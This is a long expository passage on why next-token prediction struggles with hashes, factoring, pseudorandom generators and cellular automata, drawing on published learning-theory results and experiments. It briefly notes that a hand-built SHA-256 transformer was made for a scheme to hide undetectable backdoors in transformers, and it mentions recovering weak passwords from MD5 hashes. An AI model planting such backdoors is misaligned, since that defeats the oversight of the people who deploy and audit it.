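Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues made a related point about language models in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, computing each token's probabilities from the tokens before it. The paper showed that for some distributions over text, no such model can compute the next-token probabilities efficiently, even though scoring a complete string is efficient. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), a paper on non-autoregressive models, adds that these probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate.

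Suppose every string contains a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. Checking a complete string is easy. But to predict the first value, a model must know whether any solution begins with "true", and a fast method for answering such questions could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. More training wouldn't help unless the model's number of parameters also grew faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

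NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so the difficult formulas might be too rare to affect the average loss. The factoring example avoids this problem by assuming hardness on average. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use it to show that text can be easy to generate but hard to predict. An efficient program can produce sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are …" by choosing the primes first and multiplying them to get m. Assume that no efficient algorithm can factor more than 1% of such products. Then, for long enough numbers, the output of any efficient autoregressive model must have a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution, where 1 would mean no overlap. A model that came closer could factor m by completing the sentence.

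Numbers with planted factors needn't have a special form either. In 2003, Adam Kalai published a simple way to draw a uniformly random number up to n together with its prime factorization. A program draws a number from 1 to n, then one from 1 to that number, and continues until it reaches 1. It multiplies the primes in this sequence to get r. If r is at most n, the program outputs r and its primes with probability r/n. If it outputs nothing, it starts again.

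Cao and Vempala's main theorem might seem to contradict their factoring example. They prove that minimising next-token loss yields a recurrent network, and that no test of bounded size can distinguish the network's next k tokens from real text. Multiplying two printed primes and comparing the product with m is a small test, so the trained network would have to print correct factors to pass it.

The network's size grows only polynomially with k, but the theorem allows its running time to grow faster than 2^k. With that much time, the network could try every possible answer. The theorem also assumes that training finds a network with minimal loss, which gradient descent may fail to do.

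*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes an efficient way to compute next-token probabilities for monotone samplers, programs that turn a random seed into a whole text so that larger seeds never produce alphabetically earlier texts. All the seeds that produce a given opening then form an unbroken interval. A model can find the interval's two ends by binary search, and its length gives the probability of that opening. The program that chooses primes and prints their product first is not monotone, since consecutive seeds give unrelated products. If factoring is hard, no efficient monotone sampler can produce the same texts.

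Printing the primes first makes the product easy to predict but leaves factoring as hard as before. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that next-token probabilities can be efficient to compute while conditioning on a property of the complete text remains hard. A model trained on "prime, prime, product" could multiply perfectly, but it would still have to factor a given product to find the primes that precede it.

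### The arrow of time in language models

Ordinary text is also easier to predict in one direction, although the difference is much smaller. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess letters forwards and backwards. They found guessing backwards much harder but scored only slightly worse. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of language models on the same web text, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. With unlimited computation, the average loss would be the same in both directions.

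For a model with 405 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens, loss was higher backward than forward by 0.76% in English and 2.65% in French, or about 0.03 and 0.11 bits per token. Loss was also lower forward in nine other languages. The forward advantage generally grew with model size and context length, though the smallest English model did slightly better backward. To check whether the tokenizer caused the difference, the team rebuilt it on reversed Greek and French text, and the effect was unchanged.

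Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained a GPT-2 model in each direction on prime factors. Each line contained two different primes below 100,000, the smaller first, followed by their product with its digits reversed, which makes multiplication easier to learn. Their results, converted here to bits, show a much larger asymmetry.

| Predictor | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
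| Unlimited computation, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 | about 25 |
| Trained model, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | about 32 |
| Unlimited computation, product first | 0 | 0 | 25.4 | about 25 |
| Trained model, product first | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 | about 43 |

The backward model learnt to divide almost perfectly. Its loss on the smaller prime was only 0.03 bits when it was given the product and the larger prime. But it gained less than a bit of information about the larger prime from the product alone. Its loss on the product was also nearly 6 bits higher than necessary, because it had failed to learn which numbers are products of two such primes. Even the forward model hadn't fully learnt to multiply.

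These numbers are too small to be cryptographically hard to factor. A program can find the smaller prime by trying the 9,592 primes below 100,000. Only about 46 million pairs are possible, so the 100 million training lines must have contained many repeats, and a large enough model could have memorised the answers. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that a model of reasonable size probably cannot represent the backward computation, because a model that could would be able to factor efficiently. This is a good argument for much longer primes, but with five-digit primes the experiment shows only what this model failed to learn.

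Natural language contains few products of large primes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a different explanation for its arrow of time. They consider texts in which one string of bits determines another through linear rules, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits. Reversing these rules usually gives rules in which each bit depends on many others, and their experiments confirmed that networks learn these denser rules less well.

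Languages might be easier to predict forwards because people can only teach each other changes to a language that are simple for someone predicting forwards. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from artificial bit strings. Papadopoulos and colleagues also leave open whether backward text is impossible for models to represent or just harder to learn.

Later experiments have found similar effects of order, including one by Finzi and colleagues on chess records. But a higher loss in one direction doesn't necessarily make a model less useful. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) compared GPT-2 models of three sizes trained forwards and backwards on twenty years of neuroscience papers. The backward models had a higher loss at every size but did about as well as the forward models on BrainBench, a test in which a model must tell the real abstract of a neuroscience study from a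 version with altered results.

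## Hashes after their plaintext: easy to compute, hard to learn from examples

If each entry in Yudkowsky's hash list put the plaintext before the hash, only the plaintext would be infeasible to predict. A predictor would incur a loss of 128 bits on a random 128-bit key, but it could then run SHA-256 once and predict the hash with no loss. A language model that hasn't learnt to compute the function would lose another 256 bits on the hash, for a total of 384 bits, the same as when the hash comes first.

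The evidence so far suggests that some network can compute SHA-256, but that training on pairs of plaintexts and hashes would not find it. A language model might still do better by carrying out the published algorithm in written steps.

### How SHA-256 works

SHA-256 first pads the message with a 1, a run of 0s and the message's length, so that the total is a multiple of 512 bits. A message of up to 55 bytes fits in one block. The function reads the block as sixteen 32-bit words, W0 to W15, and extends them to 64 words with the rule

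W_t = W_(t−16) + σ0(W_(t−15)) + W_(t−7) + σ1(W_(t−2)).

All additions are modulo 2^32, so a carry out of the top bit disappears. σ0 makes three copies of a word, rotates one by 7 places and another by 18, shifts the third by 3, and combines them with XOR. The XOR gives 1 in each position where an odd number of the copies have a 1. σ1 does the same with different distances.

The function also keeps a state of eight words, a to h, which start from fixed public values taken from the square roots of the first eight primes. Each of the 64 steps, usually called rounds, uses one word of the extended message and one public constant K_t to compute

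T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K_t + W_t

T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c).

Σ0 and Σ1 each XOR three rotated copies of a word. Ch uses each bit of e to choose between the matching bits of f and g, and Maj takes the majority of three bits. Every word in the state then shifts one place, and the old h drops out. The new a is T1 + T2, and the new e is the old d plus T1. After the last round, the function adds the starting values to the eight words and outputs the result.

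Hashing one block takes 600 additions, about 670 rotations and shifts, and about 1,000 logical operations. Each operation is trivial, but every round depends on the result of the previous round.

### A network that computes it

*Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes a transformer that computes SHA-256 using weights its programmer chose without any training. The programmer built it because a scheme for hiding undetectable backdoors in transformers needed a strong hash. Tracr, an existing compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, became numerically unstable on inputs longer than about 400 tokens, and a SHA-256 block has 512 bits, so the programmer wrote the layers for each operation by hand. Attention layers move bits between positions, and the layers between them do the logic. The finished network gave the correct hash of "hello world", which begins b94d27b9.

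This network is far deeper than any language model. To add two numbers, it computes the carries, shifts them and adds them back in, repeating this 32 times. 600 additions therefore take 19,200 rounds, each of which needs several layers. The network can also attend to later positions in the input, which a language model can't.

A better design would need far fewer layers, because standard circuits settle the carries of a 32-bit addition in about five levels instead of 32, and wide layers might do it in fewer. But if each round of SHA-256 took four layers, which is a rough guess, the 64 rounds for one block would take 256 layers, and the largest GPT-3 had 96. Extra words between the plaintext and the hash wouldn't help, since they give the model more positions to compute in but no more layers in sequence. The model also can't start with an easy part of the hash, because the first word printed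 comes from the last round.

Nobody has proved that a network needs this much depth. A very shallow network could store the answer for every possible message, but there are 2^440 messages of 55 bytes. There may be a network between these extremes that fits in one forward pass of a large model.

### Why pairs alone would not teach it

A 10,000-bit program for SHA-256 would save 256 bits per entry, so after about forty entries it would have saved more bits than it takes up. The time-bounded entropy of the hashes is therefore almost zero, yet the loss of a network trained on the list would very probably not fall below 256 bits per hash.

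Language models do learn base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. Each base64 character depends on only six bits of the input, so a model can learn the code piece by piece, and each piece lowers the loss. In SHA-256, by contrast, an error in any of the first 60 rounds makes the whole hash useless. The 61st round is the first that could lower the loss when a network learns it, because the two new words it computes move to the fourth and eighth places by the end and so appear in the hash.

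No theorem can show that SHA-256 is unlearnable, because it is a single public function. A learner could ignore its examples, print the published program, and predict every hash perfectly. The theorems about pseudorandom functions cover a family of functions with a secret key, and they rule out an efficient learner that succeeds for a typical key.

The theorems are still relevant because SHA-256 belongs to a family of this kind. Cryptographers believe that replacing its eight public starting words with a secret 256-bit key produces a pseudorandom function on single blocks. The standard security argument for HMAC, a widely used way of authenticating messages, relies on a similar assumption. Ordinary SHA-256 on one block is the member of this family whose key everybody knows.

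Gradient descent from random initial weights makes no use of what is special about these eight numbers. If it could learn the standard function from input-output pairs, it would presumably also learn the version with a random key, which would break the pseudorandom function. This isn't a proof, since training might succeed for one key and fail for nearly all others, but there is no known reason why a key built from the square roots of small primes should be easier.

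Unlike the learner in those theorems, a language model trains on text that contains the specification of SHA-256 and many programs that implement it. Learning to predict that text teaches the model to state the algorithm and write code for it. It doesn't give the model a circuit that runs all 64 rounds before the next token, because reciting the description never requires one.

### Learning with the steps shown

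Training is much easier if the text includes the intermediate steps. Magen and colleagues proved this for a very simple predictor, a single neuron that generates text one bit at a time. The neuron multiplies each earlier bit by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. It then adds this bit to the text and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

They showed that one such neuron can carry out any circuit of threshold gates, and therefore any polynomial-time computation, by printing the value of each gate in turn. The neuron has only one weight for each distance back in the text, so two wires that spanned the same distance would have to share a weight. The proof avoids this by spacing the gates so that no two pairs are equally far apart. For example, positions 1, 2, 5 and 7 work because the six gaps between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Positions 1, 2 and 3 would fail because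 the gap of 1 occurs twice.

A circuit with s gates needs on the order of s² generated bits. If a circuit for SHA-256 has around 100,000 gates, that is about ten billion bits per block. Nobody would compute hashes this way, but the result is useful for understanding learning.

If the training text includes every intermediate bit, each bit shows whether a certain weighted sum was above or below the threshold, which gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. Linear programming solves these inequalities efficiently. If the text includes only the input and the final answer, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, assuming one-way functions exist. The weights might encode a pseudorandom function and its key, and a learner that predicted the final answers would break that function.

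The single-neuron result builds on *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues (2025). That paper introduced the setting in which one predictor generates every step, and it contrasted supervised steps with final answers. But its simulation of a circuit grew exponentially with the circuit's depth, so it was efficient only for constant-depth circuits. Its hardness result therefore needed an assumption about learning those circuits in particular.

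Magen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they recorded an image classifier's internal activations on 4,000 pictures and trained a single neuron to reproduce them step by step. The neuron agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of test images. However, it used an activation function other than the threshold, and it learnt from complete traces of the classifier's computation, which ordinary text almost never provides.

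The steps must also be small enough to learn. Suppose a text included the state of SHA-256 after every round. The lowest bit of the new word a is, apart from a constant, the XOR of ten bits, two of which are functions of three bits each. Gradient descent has trouble learning parities of this kind when the relevant positions aren't given in advance. If the text also included the result of each rotation, XOR and addition separately, the model would have much simpler functions to learn.

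Intermediate steps help only if they are informative. In Kearns and Valiant's RSA example, the text included the successive squares of the ciphertext, which anyone could have computed, so the learner gained nothing from them.

There is a similar result about labels at every position for formal languages. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) considers a learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language. At each position, the learner also sees which symbols could come next in some valid string and whether the string so far is already valid. A language model gets less information, since ordinary text shows only the symbol that did come next.

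For simple rules, the extra labels greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a string of fixed length is valid whenever its second bit is 1 and its fourth is 0. A learner can work out the whole rule from one valid string, because the labels show that 0 cannot come second, 1 cannot come fourth, and either bit is allowed in every other position. Without these labels, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to the length of the string.

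But any rule for N-bit strings can be disguised by adding one bit. The longer string counts as valid if the first N bits satisfy the original rule or if the last bit is 1. Since a final 1 always makes the string valid, both symbols are possible at each of the first N positions, and the labels there are the same for every rule. Only the label for the last bit depends on the rule, because 0 is possible there exactly when the first N bits satisfy it.

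The learner again has only one useful label per string. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning such rules from single labels is as hard as breaking RSA, even when a small finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states) can check them. Bhattamishra and colleagues claimed in a 2023 workshop paper that efficient learning was possible in this setting, but they now say that the claim was wrong. Their new result covers learners that use any kind of predictor, including neural networks.

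Training on a plaintext followed by its SHA-256 hash has the same weakness. The model must predict 64 hexadecimal digits, but none of them shows which part of its computation went wrong.

### Carrying out the algorithm in writing

A model that has read the specification could work through the rounds in text before giving the hash. One block takes about 2,300 operations, so writing each result as eight hexadecimal digits would take about 18,000 characters. To get the whole hash right half the time, the model could average no more than about one error per 3,300 operations.

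The closest published test uses MD5, which also has 64 rounds but only four words of state and fewer than half as many additions. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tools for the individual operations. The model had to call them in the right order and carry the four words from one call to the next. A correct run takes two calls to set up, three in each round and two to finish, for a total of 196. To rule out memorised answers, Pai and Xian avoided famous test strings and included random ones.

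In 105 sessions with the hosting provider Fireworks, the model produced 34 digests, 21 of them correct. That is 62% of the completed runs but only 20% of all sessions, though some of the unfinished ones were development runs that the researchers had stopped. With another provider, Groq, the same model produced only two digests in 73 runs, both wrong. If errors were independent, even a 62% success rate over 196 dependent calls implies that the model handled about 99.8% of calls correctly.

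Ordinary code did all the arithmetic, so these figures don't measure how well the model can hash without tools. The most common fresh error was in moving the four words to their new places after a round. Some long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context mattered most. When Pai and Xian moved the same text from the model's reasoning channel into its visible messages, runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

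They also replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which computed each operation three times and took the majority answer. They report that the two copies together can compute a hash without an external tool for exact arithmetic. The second copy's typical mistake was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2^32 from a correct sum. Both researchers work for a company that develops tools for AI agents. The paper is a preprint, and they say its run counts are not yet final.

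Apparently no one has published a test of a language model computing full SHA-256 in written steps, or computing MD5 or SHA-256 in a single pass on strings it could not have memorised. Two 2026 benchmarks come close. One of them, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), includes MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 among its 18 types of task. Without tools, six models averaged 69.4% on the easy tasks and 15.5% on the hard ones, but these averages also cover arithmetic, trivia and scheduling. The benchmark was designed on the assumption that models can't hash new strings. Its hard hashing tasks use custom functions with altered constants, which work like a secret key if the model never sees them.

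*Think Fast* (2026) has 1,500 problems in which a model must compute chains of hash functions in one forward pass. The eight functions are short programs written for the test, and each outputs a number from 0 to 255. A model could do well on these problems and still be far from able to compute the 64 rounds of SHA-256.

Ordinary next-token training gives a model no practice at computing hashes step by step in writing, because the hash comes straight after the plaintext in documents, with no working in between. Training that rewards useful reasoning before a prediction, like the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, would reward this skill, since one correct evaluation would make all 256 bits of the hash predictable. But the working would not fit within their 2,048-token limit, and a reward for the final prediction can strengthen only what a model already does correctly some of the time.

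## Number generators and cellular automata: hard targets that networks partly learn

A network learning SHA-256 gains almost nothing until it has nearly the whole computation right. Many other simple programs produce output that looks just as random but contains smaller patterns, which a network can find one at a time. Simulations and games, for example, usually get their random numbers from generators designed for speed and good statistics rather than security.

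### Linear congruential generators

The simplest generator in wide use is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the one before it:

x_(t+1) = a · x_t + c (mod m).

The multiplier a, the increment c and the modulus m stay fixed. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start at 1, the sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

and then it returns to 1. It passes through all sixteen possible values before repeating. When m is a power of two (4 or more), this happens whenever c is odd and a leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4.

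Anyone who knows the modulus can predict the rest of the sequence from three numbers. Subtracting consecutive numbers cancels c, so 11 − 8 must equal a · (8 − 1) modulo 16. The only multiplier that fits is 5, since 7 × 5 = 35, which is 3 modulo 16. The increment is then 8 − 5 = 3. If m is 2^32 and the generator is a random one of this full-period kind, a predictor using this method has a loss of 32 bits on the first number, 31 on the second, 30 on the third and zero after that. A version with 88 bits of state passes BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, although cryptanalysts have known how to predict such generators since the 1980s.

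Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained GPT-style transformers on these sequences. In their first experiment, they kept the modulus fixed but tested on sequences whose multipliers and increments were absent from training, so the network had to work out each new sequence from its opening numbers. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head (the component that fetches information from earlier positions) learnt to do this from 100,000 sequences.

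The network used a weakness in the low-order bits and did not find the three-number method. In the sequence above, the last bit alternates between 1 and 0, the last two bits repeat every four numbers, and the last three repeat every eight. Numbers eight places apart, such as 1 and 9 or 8 and 0, therefore differ only in their top bit. In general, the number 2^k places back has the same last k bits as the next number.

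The network's accuracy rose in steps, with a jump each time the context reached a power of two. To find out why, Tao and colleagues examined its internals. Its vectors for numbers grouped them by whether they were odd or even, then by their remainder on division by 4, and so on through higher powers of two. The attention head gave the most weight to the number 2^k places back, where 2^k is the largest power of two available, and the next most to the number half as far back. When the team blocked all but the strongest link, the network could still copy the last k bits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Restoring the second link improved the copying, but predictions of the higher bits stayed poor, so the network must predict those bits from the many weaker links to other positions.

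This method needs far more context than the three-number method, but a network can learn it gradually. Each additional low bit the network predicts correctly reduces the loss by up to one bit, even if it can't predict the others.

A second experiment also varied the modulus and tested the network on moduli absent from training. The network now needed at least three layers. One head in the first layer attended to the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus because every number in the sequence is smaller than the modulus. To test this, the team ran the network on a sequence with modulus 2,048 but swapped in the head's output from a sequence with modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Other heads grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by small numbers such as 3, 4 and 14. For a modulus divisible by 49, disabling the head that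 handled the factor 7 left the network unable to predict the base-7 digits. How the network computes the higher digits for an unfamiliar modulus remains unclear.

The network first learnt the training sequences that repeated within the context, which it could predict by copying. It learnt the sequences that required the rule much later, and its accuracy on unseen moduli rose at the same time. Networks trained only on the short, repeating sequences never generalised.

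With a fixed modulus, two-layer networks reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2^32. Training for the largest modulus took about 22 hours on four A100 processors. The context the networks needed grew as roughly the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many numbers. For unseen moduli, the team tested values up to 2^16 and measured the context needed for 60% accuracy.

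Running a generator with known constants is easier than inferring those constants. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that a one-layer transformer can run a linear congruential generator. They also construct a 17-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps to run the Mersenne Twister, a more elaborate generator with a period of 2^19937 − 1. Their trained networks reached near-perfect accuracy on Mersenne Twister output, but this was measured on the training data, which was at most 4,096 numbers per network, few enough to memorise.

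### Permuted generators

Permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the Python library NumPy, keep a linear congruential sequence hidden and output a scrambled version of it. One small variant has a 16-bit state and an 8-bit output. It combines the two halves of the state with XOR, then rotates the result by zero to seven places, depending on the top three bits of the state. Each output is compatible with 256 states. The scrambling also hides the short cycles of the low bits, so these generators pass the BigCrush suite of statistical tests with only 49 bits of state.

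Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained four-layer networks on several generators of this type, again testing on unseen multipliers and increments. With 16-bit states, networks trained on a single variant predicted its output almost perfectly after 128 numbers. A network trained on a mixture needed 512 numbers to pass 90% accuracy, partly because it first had to identify the variant. By the 128th number, its third layer represented the variants differently, even though the sequences had no labels.

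Even when the team truncated each 16-bit linear congruential state to its top bit, a network predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time. A predictor that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% probability to each prediction has an average loss of about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

For moduli from 2^14 to 2^22, the context needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus, or 64 numbers for the smallest and 1,024 for the largest. A plausible reason is that the lower half of the hidden state repeats every √m steps, and after half that many steps all of its bits except the top one have returned to their earlier values. Tao and Barkeshli saw accuracy jump at powers of two here as well, but did not investigate which patterns the network used.

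The larger moduli required more than longer contexts. At a modulus of 2^20, a network that started from random weights reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th number after 75,000 training steps. Training succeeded when the team started from a network that had already learnt the 2^18 generator and mixed in sequences from that smaller generator, which fell from 1% of the data to zero. Most of the benefit came from starting with the trained network.

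The team found one reason skill carries over between sizes. The network groups outputs by the lengths of their runs of zeros, regardless of where those runs begin, so 00101111 and 01011110 fall into the same group. This representation suits a generator that rotates its output by varying amounts, and it works equally well for longer numbers. Once a network has it, the deeper layers can start to improve immediately.

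A small network could learn the 2^20 generator with the help of easier examples, but not by training on that generator alone for the same number of steps. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because ordinary text rarely contains a graded series of simpler versions of the same puzzle.

Tao and Barkeshli say their results go beyond published attacks because the network isn't given the multiplier or the increment. But one published attack is far stronger in other respects. In 2020 Charles Bouillaguet, Florette Martinez and Julia Sauvage recovered the state of NumPy's full 128-bit generator from the multiplier and 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 processor-hours. The largest generator in the transformer experiments had about four million states. If the square-root pattern continued to 128 bits, a network would need a context of 2^63 numbers.

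The same paper leaves for future work whether transformers can learn to predict cryptographically secure generators. If a generator is secure, then by definition no efficient algorithm, including a trained transformer, can predict its output noticeably better than chance. Experiments could still show how much scrambling it takes before networks stop making progress.

### Three rules, three kinds of difficulty

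Cellular automata let researchers vary the difficulty while keeping the program almost the same. Finzi and colleagues compared three rules by training transformers to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | New value of each cell | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's old value | Fell quickly and levelled off |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's old value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour was 1 | Did not fall |
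| 54 | Its own old value, flipped if either neighbour was 1 | Fell slowly throughout training |

Rule 15 is easy because its flips cancel over 48 steps. Each cell ends up with the value that began 48 places to its left, counting around the ring, so the network only has to copy. Rule 54 differs from Rule 30 only in which of the three cells supplies the value to be flipped, but it produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network can learn some of these patterns before others, and each one improves its predictions. Rule 54 had much more epiplexity (structure that a limited learner can extract) than Rule 15 or Rule 30.

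Finzi and colleagues treat the output of Rule 30 as intractable for a predictor with limited computation, but the limit has to be very tight. Running 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 simple updates, which any computer can do in a fraction of a millisecond. The loss stayed high for transformers that had at most nine layers and had to output the answer directly. In the same team's forward and reverse comparison, transformers learnt to run Rule 30 forward for eight steps. Going from eight steps to 48 was therefore enough to make a learnable target effectively random for this kind of network.

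A further experiment with Rule 54 compared two ways of predicting 64 steps ahead. Some models printed the final row directly, and others first printed intermediate rows, one every four steps. Printing intermediate rows gave worse results with little compute. Above a certain amount of compute, it suddenly became better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the models having learnt to apply the short rule repeatedly, whereas the direct models needed a growing collection of facts about moving patterns and their collisions. If so, the models with less compute learnt more about Rule 54's behaviour because they didn't have enough to simulate it. The researchers expect this reversal to be uncommon in natural data, where more computation normally reveals more structure.

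A language model can also learn the overall distribution of a process without predicting any particular outcome. The Lorenz equations are a simple model of convection in which small differences grow exponentially. The team had a language model predict a state so far ahead that small differences would have grown by a factor of about ten trillion. Giving the model the starting point did not improve its predictions, but it learnt the butterfly-shaped region where the states eventually lie.

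### A murder mystery with the culprit chosen first

A predictor may also have to work out something that the writer knew from the start. Finzi and colleagues quote an example that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in 2019. He argued that a model able to predict the criminal's name when it is revealed near the end of a murder mystery must have worked out from the evidence who did it. But the author may have chosen the murderer before writing the clues, and so never had to solve the case.

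The culprit's name is a planted answer, like the plaintext in Yudkowsky's hash list, but the novelist has also planted clues that allow partial progress. A hash has no such clues. With six equally likely suspects, a predictor loses 2.6 bits on the name, or 1.6 if it can rule out three of them. But Sutskever's "must" is too strong, since a model could also do better than chance by learning that the murderer is seldom the first suspect.

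Finzi and colleagues built a version with Rule 30 in which doing well requires recovering the missing information. Each text gives a random row of 32 cells without the first h cells, then the complete row four steps later. The program that writes the text has all 32 starting cells and only needs to run the rule.

In four steps, a cell can affect only itself and the four cells on each side. With five adjacent hidden cells, 13 of the 32 output cells depend on at least one of them, and a predictor that treated those 13 separately could lose as much as 13 bits. But the hidden cells can be filled in only 32 ways, so a predictor could run the rule on every candidate and discard those that don't match each output cell as it appears. This would reduce its total loss to five bits.

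For values of h from 0 to 5, the trained networks' loss fell to h bits, and the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. The team calls this consistent with the networks trying all 2^h candidates and eliminating those that don't fit. They inferred this strategy from the loss and the computation. Unlike Tao and colleagues, they did not look for it inside their networks. Six values of h are a short range, and a network might reach the same loss in another way, perhaps by storing a table of local patterns.

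If the networks do search, their search is easy. Testing one candidate takes four steps on about a dozen cells, whereas testing a Bitcoin nonce takes 128 steps of SHA-256. If each additional hidden cell doubled the computation, hiding 40 cells would multiply it by about a trillion.

Part of the difficulty comes from the order in which the output cells appear in the text. Under Rule 30, changing the leftmost input cell that affects an output cell always flips that output cell. Suppose five input cells are hidden and the text lists the ninth output cell first, then the eighth, and so on to the left. The predictor would have a loss of one bit on each of the first five cells listed, and each of those cells would reveal one hidden cell by a direct calculation. The predictor would then know the whole input without having tested any combinations.

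### Filling in missing probabilities

A second experiment replaced search with a kind of inference that is easy to learn. A Markov chain produces a sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Finzi and colleagues generated random chains with eight symbols. Each text contained a table followed by a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from the chain. The table had one column for each symbol, which gave the probabilities of each symbol that could follow it. The team removed h of the eight columns.

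When a symbol's column is present, the best prediction uses the probabilities in it. When the column is missing, a predictor can estimate them from the sequence so far. Suppose the symbol C has appeared ten times and D has followed it seven times. If every possible column was initially equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that D comes next is (7 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 44%. If D does come next, the loss is 1.2 bits, compared with 3 bits for guessing evenly among the eight symbols.

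The program that writes the text has the complete table, so it never makes such an estimate. Yet whenever only some columns were missing, the networks' final loss matched that of a predictor that reads the available columns and estimates the others. The loss curves suggest that the networks first learnt to read the table. For the missing columns, they began by using only how often each symbol occurred overall, and later learnt to count what followed each symbol.

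Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when the table was complete or entirely missing, since each extreme requires only one of the two skills. This is stronger evidence than the hidden-cell experiment that prediction can teach an ability the source of the data never used. The theoretical loss is known both with and without the skill, and the networks reached the lower loss. The evidence is still indirect, but it doesn't depend on how computation grows over a few settings.

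### Chess with the final board first

Finzi and colleagues used chess games from the website Lichess to test whether a harder order of the same text teaches a model something useful elsewhere. They trained one set of models on the moves followed by the final board, and another on the final board followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the model must find a game that leads to the board, whereas in the first it can work out the board by following the moves.

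Putting the board first raised both loss and epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, probably because the models then learnt only surface patterns common to both orders. The team also trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, using nine categories based on the chess engine Stockfish.

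Finzi and colleagues conclude that having to infer the moves forced the board-first model to represent the board better. The format of the tests may also have helped it. The evaluation examples gave a board and then the answer, which resembles the board-first training text, whereas the moves-first model had seen boards only at the end of a line. The board-first model had no advantage on the puzzles, which consisted of sequences of moves. A fairer comparison would give both models practice at reading a board from the start of a text before testing them.

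Even so, the result is a reason not to judge training text by its loss alone. A model can learn different skills from two texts that contain the same facts, and it may learn more from the one with the higher final loss.

### Abilities the generator never used

These experiments support part of Yudkowsky's argument, because in these small cases training produced abilities that the source never used. The Markov program never estimates a probability from examples, and a linear congruential generator never infers its own modulus, but gradient descent found networks that do each of these things.

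Finzi and colleagues think the best time-limited program for predicting a text can probably be longer than the program that generated it by any amount, but they have not proved this. They do prove that, if one-way functions exist, some n-bit texts have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. This lower bound is tiny compared with what language models seem to learn, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. The proof also gives no example of such a text.

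The conditions were also much more favourable than in general language training. Each network was trained only on one narrow family of sequences, and the dataset for the largest permuted generator contained 5.4 billion numbers. Such sequences would be rare in a general language model's training data.

None of these abilities exceeds what people can do. Statisticians estimate transition probabilities by counting, and mathematicians knew about the short cycles of low-order bits long before transformers were trained on them. In some passages of ordinary writing, small improvements beyond human ability may still help a model predict the text, just as being slightly better than the author at weighing evidence helps a reader predict a detective story.

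## Hashes the model has seen before: memorisation and the loss floor

Training cannot teach a model to invert a hash function, but the model can memorise the answer to a particular hash. The critics' claim that unpredictable tokens only add a constant to the loss assumes that the training updates from many different strings cancel out. When the same string appears repeatedly, its updates all push in the same direction, and the loss on that string falls.

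### Passwords and canaries

The MD5 hash of "password" begins 5f4dcc3b, and many web pages print the two together. Cook points out in *reversing an md5 hash* (2019) that a quick web search may be enough to recover a weak password from its hash. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Google as a password cracker* (2007), the writer tried to find the password behind an MD5 hash by hashing every word in a dictionary, then every word in a Russian one. Neither produced a match, so the writer turned to Google.

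A language model trained on such pages could learn the same pairs. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many password hashes a model can reverse from memory, but people have documented models reproducing another random string, the BIG-bench canary.

A canary string is a unique sequence that marks a document so that developers can exclude it from their training data and others can check whether they did. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a canary in the form of a GUID, a 128-bit identifier. The usual kind of GUID has 122 random bits, so a model that had never seen a particular GUID would have less than one chance in 10^36 of printing it correctly.

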